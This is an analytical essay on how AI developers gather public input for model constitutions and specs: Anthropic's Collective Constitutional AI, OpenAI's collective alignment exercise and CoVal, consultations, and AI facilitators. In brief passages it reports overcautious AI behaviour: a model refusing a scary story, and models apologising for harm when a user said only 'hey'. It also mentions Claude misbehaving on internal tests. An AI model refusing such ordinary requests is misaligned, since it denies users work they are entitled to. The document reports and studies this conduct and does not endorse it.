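Seven of the seed statements came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution, including "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty." The organisers wrote the others to cover a range of views. The seeds included statements that the AI should be obedient to the user and that it should put marginalised communities first. In pilots without seeds, participants often didn't know what kind of statement to write.

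Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that announced the results, argues that the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than other statements. This claim can be partly checked against the final text, which includes nine of the 21 seeds, either alone or merged with participants' statements. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's principles. The organisers therefore wrote at least part of nine of the constitution's 75 principles. One of them, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", matches Anthropic's own constitution word for word, as the two lists in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* show.

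That isn't strong evidence of steering. Slightly under half of all the statements passed the cut-off, so the seeds as a whole did about as well as the rest. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's principles passed, but this may show only that few people favour torture or threats. Seeds don't usually have an advantage with voters either. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, in which organisers wrote a median of 23 opening seeds. Most voters agreed with 70% of those seeds, compared with 84% of participants' own statements.

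The seed statements did more to obscure what the public contributed. Anthropic's post gives the principle about "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment" as an example of overlap between the public's constitution and its own, but that principle entered the process as a seed based on Anthropic's principles. The organisers also wrote the two "conflicting public statements" that the post quotes as failing to win consensus. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The votes on these statements are evidence of what participants thought, but they can't show what participants would have raised unprompted.

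### Three-quarters of the statements removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Huang and colleagues write at one point that participants submitted 275, but that must be the number left. They also report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. They may have divided by the 1,127 statements instead, which gives about 34, or the total may include votes from people they later excluded. Neither discrepancy affects which principles were included.

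CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible. Where possible, it rewrote a statement instead, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

Keeping about 24% of submissions is unusually strict. In the 112 conversations for which Gelauff could compare approvals, organisers approved 38% of participants' statements overall. The pilots had attracted a lot of spam, which may explain the difference, and removing spam harms nobody.

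The other grounds required more judgement. CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but a model that can send email could report a crime. CIP also removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI, although who may use a powerful tool is a question of values. A rule against infeasible statements lets whoever understands the technology decide what counts as infeasible, the kind of dependence on experts that Michels described. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

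Removing duplicates also erases evidence of how many people had the same idea. If a participant restated a seed statement in her own words, her version was presumably removed, because the seed was there first.

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped build the software, accept that moderation can introduce bias and write that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" for now. Gelauff notes that Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statements, so participants whose statements are rejected have no prompt to object.

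### How Polis measures consensus

Polis sorts people by how they vote. It arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills the gap with that statement's average vote. It leaves out people who have cast fewer than seven votes.

Polis then uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the two dimensions along which people differ most, and places everyone on a map of those dimensions. People who vote alike end up close together. The software tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters and picks the number that produces the tightest and best-separated clusters. Anthropic and CIP's participants fell into two clusters.

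These clusters don't have to match any social group. If 50 participants have a disability but vote like everyone else on most subjects, they won't form their own cluster. When they object to a statement about disability, their votes count only as slight dissent within larger clusters.

The organisers ranked statements by a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the agreement rates in the different clusters:

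C = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ, where Pᵢ = (Aᵢ + 1) / (Nᵢ + 2)

Here k is the number of clusters, Nᵢ is the number of people in cluster i who voted on the statement, and Aᵢ is the number of them who agreed. Adding 1 to Aᵢ and 2 to Nᵢ keeps the estimate close to one half when there are few votes. A pass adds to Nᵢ but not to Aᵢ, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose 800 people fall into one cluster and 200 into another, and everybody votes on two invented statements:

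| Statement | Agreement among the 800 | Agreement among the 200 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should refuse to write insults | 95% | 75% | 91% | 0.71 |
| The AI should point out its mistakes | 85% | 87% | 85.4% | 0.74 |

The organisers' cut-off was 0.723. The statement about insults has 56 more supporters than the one about mistakes, but it fails because a quarter of the smaller cluster doesn't support it. Ignoring the small adjustment for low vote counts, it needed three more supporters in the cluster of 200 or 12 more in the cluster of 800 to pass.

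This is meant to protect minorities. A simple count would let the 800 fill the constitution with rules that many of the 200 dislike. Any statement that scores 0.723 must have at least that much support in every cluster, because no agreement rate can exceed 1.

But a small cluster can only block statements and needs support from the others to get one in, so contested subjects tend to disappear from the text. The remaining principles include some that hardly anyone could oppose, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". The organisers also set no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, and left that to the model.

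The number of clusters also affects the scores. A statement that 90% of every cluster supports scores 0.81 with two clusters and 0.66 with four. More clusters would have lowered the cut-off too, because Anthropic and CIP set it by counting down from the top of the list. They would still have included about as much material, but some of it would have differed, because splitting a large cluster can expose a group of dissenters inside it.

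The software suggests the number of clusters, but only within limits that its developers set. As votes come in, it builds each new map from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. He doesn't claim that his figures are more accurate, and he advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting ends.

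Timing can affect a score too. If 9 out of 10 voters in each of two clusters agree with a statement, it scores 0.69 and fails. If 90 out of 100 in each agree, it scores 0.80 and passes, although the level of support is the same. Small and colleagues acknowledge that statements submitted early collect more votes, and the seed statements were there from the start. Polis gives new statements a boost to compensate. But it also shows popular statements more often, and Gelauff warns that a statement may rarely be seen again if the first few people choose "pass". The 275 statements averaged up to 139 votes each, so low vote counts probably hurt only statements that arrived late or did poorly with their first voters.

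### From a ranking to 75 principles

The organisers had to decide how far down the ranking to go. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the public list until they had 95 ideas there too, which produced the cut-off of 0.723. They matched the number because they wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly and didn't know whether the training method would work on a much longer or shorter text.

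Both reasons are sensible for an experiment, but as a result the length of the company's text determined how much of the public's text was kept. The cut-off was also close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements probably fell just short. Reaching the figure of 95 also required judgement, because people can differ over whether "honest and objective" is one idea or two. Two people independently divided the public's statements into ideas and then settled their disagreements.

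Next, three people merged similar statements by grouping them independently and then agreeing on a combined version. For example, ten statements about objectivity became four principles. Most of the mergers look faithful, but some lost part of what participants had asked for. One participant wanted the AI to provide "facts, and all possible solutions to questions". This statement was merged with two others and then reworded into a principle about being "grounded in facts" and answering accurately, which left out the request for all possible solutions. A different principle does favour acknowledging more than one correct answer, so the idea wasn't lost entirely.

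For one principle, readers can't check from the paper which statements were merged. The principle is about accepting people of all races, ages and religions, but its entry lists statements about asking users for clarification, evidently copied from another row by mistake. The published data should show which statements belonged there.

Merging also changed how much each idea counted. Training applies the principles one at a time, so an idea that appears in several of them has more influence. Removing duplicates prevented a popular idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it. But the organisers didn't do the same to Anthropic's constitution, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. Repetition could therefore give a theme more weight in the company's constitution, but mostly not in the public's. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some ways have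 better preserved majority opinion, and that it isn't sure it made the right trade-off.

Finally, the organisers turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" changed little when it became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but absolute rules changed more. Participants had written that AI "should never control humans", and this became a preference for the answer "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", so one would still be chosen if both were controlling. The training method required comparisons, so even the template that left the sentence unchanged would have had this effect.

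*C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write good constitutions, began with 495 items from earlier work. It discarded the finished public constitution because the organisers had modified what the public wrote, and kept some of the participants' own statements instead.

### What changed in the model

The organisers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. They estimated that the two texts shared about half their concepts. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

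The two models scored about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information, the public's model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including age, race and disability.

People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's post also reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper by Huang and colleagues reports a barely significant gap of 22 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

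On political survey questions, the public's model gave answers that were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, as its principles on impartiality would suggest. Asking the public how a chatbot should behave therefore differs from making one that shares the public's opinions.

Some of the public's wording evidently reached the model. One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while Anthropic's model began one about a girl alone at home. The people who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary probably weren't thinking of requests for scary stories. They never saw examples of how a principle would affect the model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest providing some in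 future. But the organisers chose prompts to bring out differences, so this example doesn't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

Anthropic's engineers made further choices that nobody had voted on. They trained both models on the same questions, which Anthropic considers a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those questions. A principle about disability, for example, can have little effect if no training question involves disability. Early versions of both models also apologised for being harmful when a user just wrote "hey", so the engineers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without the people who invented the method. An outside group with its own constitution would have depended on those people even more.

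CIP called the project a success, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that the model's good performance points towards more democratic AI. The test results show that a developer can train a model on such a constitution while losing little capability. But the results would look much the same if the organisers had written all 75 principles themselves. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution.

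### Did the organisers capture it?

The organisers clearly had disproportionate influence, which is one of the four requirements for capture. Four people made most of the choices that turned 1,127 statements into 75 principles, while participants could only vote on statements and suggest new ones.

Their influence may also have been unauthorised, but that is harder to say. The instructions told participants that AI researchers were running the process and would use the results as rules for training a chatbot, which implies some editing. They less clearly covered a cut-off based on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues don't mention telling participants how the researchers would choose the winning statements.

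Participants had no way to remove the organisers' influence. They could send questions or complaints through a form, but the organisers describe no procedure for restoring a rejected statement, and they didn't ask participants to approve the finished text. But capture means a lasting state, and this was a single experiment, which counts against calling it capture.

The remaining condition is that the influence changed the outcome against the participants' wishes, and nobody has shown that it did. About half of the concepts in the public constitution differed from those in Anthropic's, so if the organisers wanted to reproduce it, they had limited success. Seed statements based on the company's principles about conspiracy theories and non-Western perspectives also didn't make it into the public constitution.

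Collective Constitutional AI had better safeguards than most public input processes. Because CIP set the moderation criteria in advance, it couldn't invent a reason to exclude a statement it disliked, although it could still interpret the criteria. The organisers selected the winning statements with a formula. Several people merged statements independently, which made it harder for one person's preferences to decide the wording. The organisers tried to change as few words as possible and published the data from before and after processing so that others could check their work.

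The main weakness is that all the checks before publication were internal. The people who merged the statements were on the team that designed the process, so they may have shared blind spots, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Disclosure also varied with the audience. The blog post discusses the judgement calls at length, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a two-page memo for policymakers, says only that the organisers "consolidated" submissions into a "publicly-designed AI constitution". It links to the post but leaves out the seeds, the moderation and the cut-off.

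### A rerun that could settle it

Anyone with the published votes can test the selection step. They could recalculate the scores with two to five clusters and several cut-offs, and see which of the statements behind the 75 principles are selected every time. If nearly all are, the number of clusters and the cut-off hardly mattered.

Testing the moderation, merging and rewording requires other people to repeat the work. Two or more outside teams who haven't seen the final text would each receive the 1,127 original statements, the votes and the written moderation criteria, and write their own constitution. Researchers could then compare these constitutions with the published one, using its 50% overlap with Anthropic's constitution as a benchmark. If the outside teams' texts shared 90% of their concepts with the published version, the organisers' discretion would have made little difference.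 If they shared only half, the published version would be no closer to other readings of the same public input than to the company's own text. It would also matter whether the differences consistently favoured Anthropic's principles.

Nobody voted on the statements that CIP rejected before participants could see them, so reanalyzing the old data can't show whether they would have passed. A new sample of Americans would have to vote on them. Opinions about AI may have changed since 2023, so the new sample should also vote on some of the statements that CIP kept, to measure how much opinions have changed.

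Researchers would need a new experiment to measure the effect of the seed statements, because every participant in 2023 joined a conversation that began with the same 21. They could randomly assign new participants to separate conversations, some starting with seeds from Anthropic's principles and others with seeds from, say, a patients' group or a trade union. If each resulting constitution leaned towards its own seeds, the people who wrote the seeds would have had real power over the text.

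## What companies do with the input they collect

Collective Constitutional AI changed only a test model. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on an exercise that had more at stake because it was meant to revise the Model Spec. The sponsor of such an exercise chooses which of the public's preferences to adopt, and participants can't make it adopt any.

### From rankings to a sentence in the Model Spec

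OpenAI had run similar pilot studies before, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, February 2025). The company said that early insights had informed some changes, though the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the August exercise had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement biased the sample.

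This time participants reviewed possible chatbot answers instead of the Model Spec itself. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Models had written four possible answers to each request to represent a range of opinions. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons and rated a list of criteria for a good answer.

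To find where these rankings departed from the Model Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers using only that document. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

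It is hard to tell from the 80% figure how far participants endorsed the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement. The ranker was also trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI concedes that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training. Running the same ranker without the Model Spec would show how much came from the text. Participants could rank only the four answers they were given, so the rankings could not show a wish that none of those answers met.

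OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and used the ranker to select the changes that improved agreement with participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then classified participants' written reasons as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each change. The researcher found points the model missed, such as the value participants would place on noticing an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

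The automated method is somewhat circular, because the ranker that measured the disagreement was also used to judge whether a change had reduced it. If the ranker misread a passage of the Model Spec, the mistake would affect both steps. The researcher's method depends on one person's reading of many comments, much as a meeting depends on the facilitator's summary. Showing participants the proposed wording would have been an obvious check on either method, but OpenAI says it did not do this directly.

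The proposals then went through internal review. Reviewers weighed them against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy and risks that the rankings couldn't reveal, while the research team kept revising the wording. The main outcomes that OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, lists are these:

| Subject | Decision | OpenAI's explanation |
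|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification | The permission applies whatever the topic, including to a particular politician, party or campaign |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, although many participants favoured it | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share of participants supported it | OpenAI already favoured it in principle, but safeguards needed more research and product work |

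The clarification appears in the October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate but may not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In another example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The approved answer gives general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because tailoring would let anyone get manipulative material by posing as their target. This is a good reason for the rule, but participants could easily have missed it while ranking answers to a single request.

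OpenAI explains its caution by noting that participants judged each answer in isolation and were not asked to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. But OpenAI designed the task that way. A sponsor that asks people for quick reactions can later discount the results for being quick reactions. If the same people had spent a weekend questioning experts on political manipulation, they might have come to agree with OpenAI. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have needed a different reason to overrule them.

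The one adopted change in the table kept the ban on targeted manipulation, while the refused proposal would have loosened it. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it is less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, since the ban is a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers can override. The public may therefore have had the most influence where the company had the least to lose, though three decisions are too few to establish a pattern.

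The case of erotica shows that public input doesn't always change the document even when the company agrees with it. According to the October version, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was still exploring how to offer it. OpenAI's 2026 account of how it writes the document says that it usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. So even a popular request that needs a year of product work will stay out of the text for most of that year.

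Readers also can't always tell which changes came from the public. An example in the October version approves a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people and adds that models can criticise pseudoscientific practices. Participants and the ranker had disagreed about criticism of pseudoscience, so the survey may have prompted this example, but it has no stated origin. A public record linking each edit to the proposal behind it would remove the doubt.

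### Criteria that nobody else rated

OpenAI later published more of what participants had said. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released a dataset of the criteria that people wanted answers to meet. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating, from the person who wrote it.

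Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could add statements for others to vote on, and an added statement could win. In CoVal, a participant who thought of something important could not find out whether the others agreed. CoVal gave less power to early or persuasive contributors because nobody could follow their lead, but it gave more power to whoever supplied the six ready-made criteria.

The method for scoring answers makes this advantage measurable. In the full version of the dataset, an answer that satisfies a criterion earns

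contribution = r × n^(1/4)

before the total is rescaled, where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 6. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, it contributes 12. A participant who writes her own criterion and gives it the maximum of 10 contributes only 10. Had the same 16 people seen her criterion and rated it 9 on average, it would have contributed 18. The formula is sensible in itself, because a rating from 16 people is better evidence than a rating from one, but the organisers' design decided which criteria could collect 16 ratings.

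A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each request, provided they don't conflict. A criterion rated only by its author could have an advantage here, because selection depends on average ratings and few people rate their own idea poorly. However, a language model first merged similar criteria and adjusted their scores, and people reviewed the output, so it is hard to say which effect was stronger. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of participants' dominant perspectives.

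One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a call to explain the Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The shorter list omits both. Its items are a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. A researcher who used only the shorter list would not learn that participants had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

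The short list nevertheless predicted people's preferences about as well as the full one. In a follow-up study on 140 of the requests, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time with either list. The full list ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the short list 76%. This supports using the short list to predict what most participants will like, but it doesn't show that the missing criteria were unimportant, because removing a minority's wishes from a list can have little effect on how well it predicts an average.

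The follow-up study also makes it harder to argue that checking the Model Spec proposals with participants was impractical. To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues invited the original participants back, and 685 returned to rank new answers to requests they had already seen. OpenAI could have asked the same people whether a proposed sentence meant what they had intended.

The CoVal dataset makes the organisers' choices easier to challenge. It includes the conflicting criteria in participants' own words, with spelling mistakes left in, after language models removed entries that were unclear, contradictory or largely irrelevant. Anyone can combine the ratings by another method and see which criteria rise or fall. But CoVal is a research tool, and scoring badly on it doesn't oblige OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI stresses that the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's.

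### Named authors and invited advisers

Anthropic relied on a small group of writers, credited by name, for the constitution it published in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. People outside the company commented, and several Claude models gave feedback on drafts. Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's approval as strong evidence that the text is right, since training on the text shapes that approval.

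Two reasonable arguments support this way of working. The constitution is meant to describe one coherent character and explain the reasons for its values, so that Claude can apply them in unforeseen situations. A list of principles approved in separate votes may contain conflicts, as the public constitution of 2023 did, and offers little help in resolving them. Critics can also hold named authors to account in public. If a passage on honesty causes trouble, critics know whom to ask about it, which they don't when OpenAI's unnamed "cross-functional stakeholders" give the final approval.

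OpenAI defends its larger group by arguing that nobody can keep every behaviour, the training process and all the consequences in mind at once. Dozens of its employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. The company also says people can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But readers cannot replace the writers at either company. Freeman wanted people in authority to answer to those who gave it to them, which at both companies is the employer rather than the public.

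Anthropic widened its consultations after the constitution came out. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) reports several months of discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company planned to talk next with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. It hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. It also wants to tell these groups what it knows about AI and its risks.

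In one discussion, scholars of neuroscience and character formation described how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the tool was part of its decisions. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

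This is better evidence of influence than a company's statement that it has listened, because readers can trace the idea from the conversation to the test. But the scholars influenced how Claude keeps to its values rather than which values it has, and Anthropic had every reason to adopt a suggestion that made its model more reliable. It would be stronger evidence if a group persuaded the company to change a value it preferred to keep.

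Critics also object to the choice of advisers. Landemore's complaint that Anthropic consulted only a handful of experts applies less to these broader talks, but the company still chooses whom to invite. Clergy and ethicists know a lot about how people form good character, but it is less clear that they can speak for a teenager who confides in Claude, or for members of their own congregations who disagree with them. Anthropic says it has met people with a cross-section of political beliefs and doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. This addresses the worry that one faith will dominate, but it doesn't help people who don't belong to any organisation a company would think to invite.

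### When consultation goes no further than the record

Some critics think participation has a more basic problem than who gets invited. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought participation would help make AI beneficial to society. They also described it as expensive, scattered across teams and poorly rewarded, and some worried about exploiting participants. The researchers concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. The interviews predate all the exercises described in this section, so they are evidence about the conditions in which labs began this work, not its current state.

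*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers an explanation for why such efforts keep disappointing people. An institution that has to account for its consultations needs things it can record, such as attendance figures, coded comments and ratings. It usually sets the categories before anyone takes part. Comments that fit them enter the record, but the most inconvenient ones, such as a demand not to build the system at all, tend to fit nowhere. The institution can then truthfully report that it consulted people. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and argue that it happens whether people act in good or bad faith.

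Their evidence comes from 22 documents about three uses of AI by American public bodies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare officials use a tool that scores families for the risk of maltreatment. The county said it had sought community input, including at six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in its evaluation were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, along with a family court judge. The documents do not record any participation by families whose data the tool would score. At one set of meetings, presenters reassured the audience that the tool used only data the county already held, which did not address whether poverty should count towards a family's score.

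Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. Campaigners fought it for years. At a hearing in 2020, Tawana Petty objected that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning, but the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police would define.

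Oakland, California, gave outsiders the most power. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this to four conditions: the law already provided for a binding refusal before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the police had to justify the technology, and the city reviewed compliance every year. Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

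The Allegheny case is the most persuasive, because a reader can compare the word "community" with the list of people the county actually met. The Detroit case is weaker. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council's official record reduced Petty's criticism to a preference, but their source for that meeting is a report by WDET, a local radio station. What a journalist chose to report can't show what the council's minutes left out. A vote against Petty also doesn't show that councillors failed to understand her, since they may have understood her and disagreed.

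The theory is also difficult to disprove in places. When Oakland's law constrained the police, Pandey and Saxena interpreted the remaining problems as the trap moving to another part of the process. Michels dealt with cases that didn't fit his theory in a similar way. Unlike him, they say a single public AI system would refute their theory if good consultation design gave the community real accountability over it without legal authority. They report finding no such system in the literature they reviewed. Pandey and Saxena both coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they disagreed.

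Parts of OpenAI's exercise match their description. The company fixed the requests, the four answers and the rating scale beforehand. Someone who thought that a chatbot should never advise teenagers about suicide could rank four pieces of advice, but could not use the ranking to reject them all. She could say so in her written reasons or in a criterion of her own, but the final dataset excluded criteria that a classifier judged largely irrelevant to the request. Other parts of the exercise don't fit the description. For example, OpenAI recorded that many participants wanted something it had refused, an inconvenient fact of the kind that, according to the theory, would be left out of the record.

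### What would bind a sponsor

When participants in an exercise like OpenAI's clearly support a change that the company dislikes, how much say they have depends on what the company agreed to beforehand. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for describing such agreements. The directory civictech.guide summarises the scale's six levels. The examples in the last column apply them to a rule about political persuasion.

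| Level | Who decides | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation alone | OpenAI writes the rule |
| 1 | The organisation, informed by a democratic process | People rank answers, and OpenAI decides what follows |
| 2 | A democratic process that produces a complete decision, subject to a veto | An assembly writes the rule, and OpenAI accepts or rejects it |
| 3 | A democratic process whose decision is binding | OpenAI has to adopt the assembly's rule |
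| 4 | A binding process that starts automatically | A new model that is much more persuasive triggers an assembly |
| 5 | Democratic bodies that also govern the processes, with checks and balances | The public decides who may call an assembly and who reviews its work |

OpenAI's collective alignment and Anthropic's consultations both belong at level 1. The step from level 1 to level 2 may matter more for hidden power than the step from level 2 to level 3. At level 1, the company's staff turn people's views into text, and a wish can be lost in the process without anyone having refused it. At level 2, participants write the complete text themselves. The company can still reject it, but everyone can see the rejection.

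A higher level isn't always better. The 1,000 people who ranked answers had not studied political manipulation, and a binding vote to allow tailored political messages could have harmed voters who never took part. A company could reasonably choose different levels for different rules. Participants might decide defaults that users can change, such as tone, while the company keeps a veto over rules on weapons or manipulation. The company would have to publish this division in advance. Otherwise, it could declare a subject too dangerous after seeing the result.

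A company can abandon a published promise, as Facebook did when it rewrote its speech rules without consulting its Oversight Board. Pandey and Saxena therefore argue that people outside an institution must have authority over it before any consultation starts. They recommend that public agencies bear the burden of proof, publish dissent and demands not to deploy, and pass an annual review as a condition of using a system. They also want funding for communities to conduct independent reviews. Trade unions, whose power did not depend on the employer, gave this kind of support to early Scandinavian projects in which workers helped design workplace technology.

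Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang seek that independence through a citizens' assembly on AI that is separate from both labs and governments. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister when the ministry held its assembly on deepfake scams. Such an assembly could choose its own questions, experts and facilitators, so a developer would not control most of the steps that OpenAI did. Random selection would reach people no company would think to invite. The organisers would still have some influence, as they did in Snohomish County.

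A worldwide assembly independent of governments would have trouble binding AI developers, because laws are the usual way to make a company do something it would rather not. Oakland's commission could constrain the police because a city ordinance gave it a role. Without legal standing, the assembly could write an excellent text that no developer had to use. Developers might sign contracts agreeing to follow the text or respond to it publicly within a fixed period, but someone would need the right to enforce the contracts and enough access to training records to spot a breach. The assembly would also need money. If the labs funded it each year, they could threaten to stop, so an endowment paid in advance would be safer.

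Companies refuse some of what the public asks for, and whether a refusal counts as hidden power depends on how the company handles it. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content doesn't count, because the company had never given participants the decision and it announced the refusal with a reason that others can dispute.

The earlier choices are harder to classify. Participants did not choose the requests they saw or the model that interpreted the Model Spec, and they had no say in which of their disagreements became proposals. A disagreement that no researcher or model turned into a proposal never reached internal review, so OpenAI never had to refuse it or explain why. Because the company has published the data, outsiders could search the rankings for large, consistent disagreements with the Model Spec, write their own proposals, and compare them with the ones OpenAI considered.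 If the missing proposals were mostly inconvenient for the company, that would be much stronger evidence of hidden power than any proposal it openly refused.

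## Experiments with AI as facilitator, summariser and delegate

OpenAI used a model to find where the public disagreed with the Model Spec. Other researchers have tested AI systems that run a discussion, summarise a group's views, or argue on a person's behalf. They hope, in part, to limit the influence of dominant speakers and biased facilitators.

The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, while well-run deliberation is too expensive for more than a few hundred participants. AI has no personal ties to the participants, and it can translate, help them put their views into words and sort thousands of contributions at little cost per extra person.

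### Calling on the quiet members

Some organisers already rely on AI to run discussions. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes Deliberative Polls in six middle-income countries, in which a Stanford University platform ran video discussions for groups of eight to ten. It controlled the speaking queue, nudged people who hadn't volunteered to talk, and moved each group through the agenda.

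The best evidence that such nudges work comes from Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. They gave groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each member received only some of the facts, selected so that the second-best city looked best to everyone. A group could identify the best city only by pooling what its members knew. The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to receive no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator.

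All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those with no facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI addressed people individually in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. The AI might well have gone back to the school nurse who lost her thread. But the human facilitators were ordinary participants recruited online, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms a trained professional. Many groups can't afford a professional, since American meeting facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

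The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Groups chose the best city 23% of the time with an AI facilitator, 30% with a human one and 31% with no help, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

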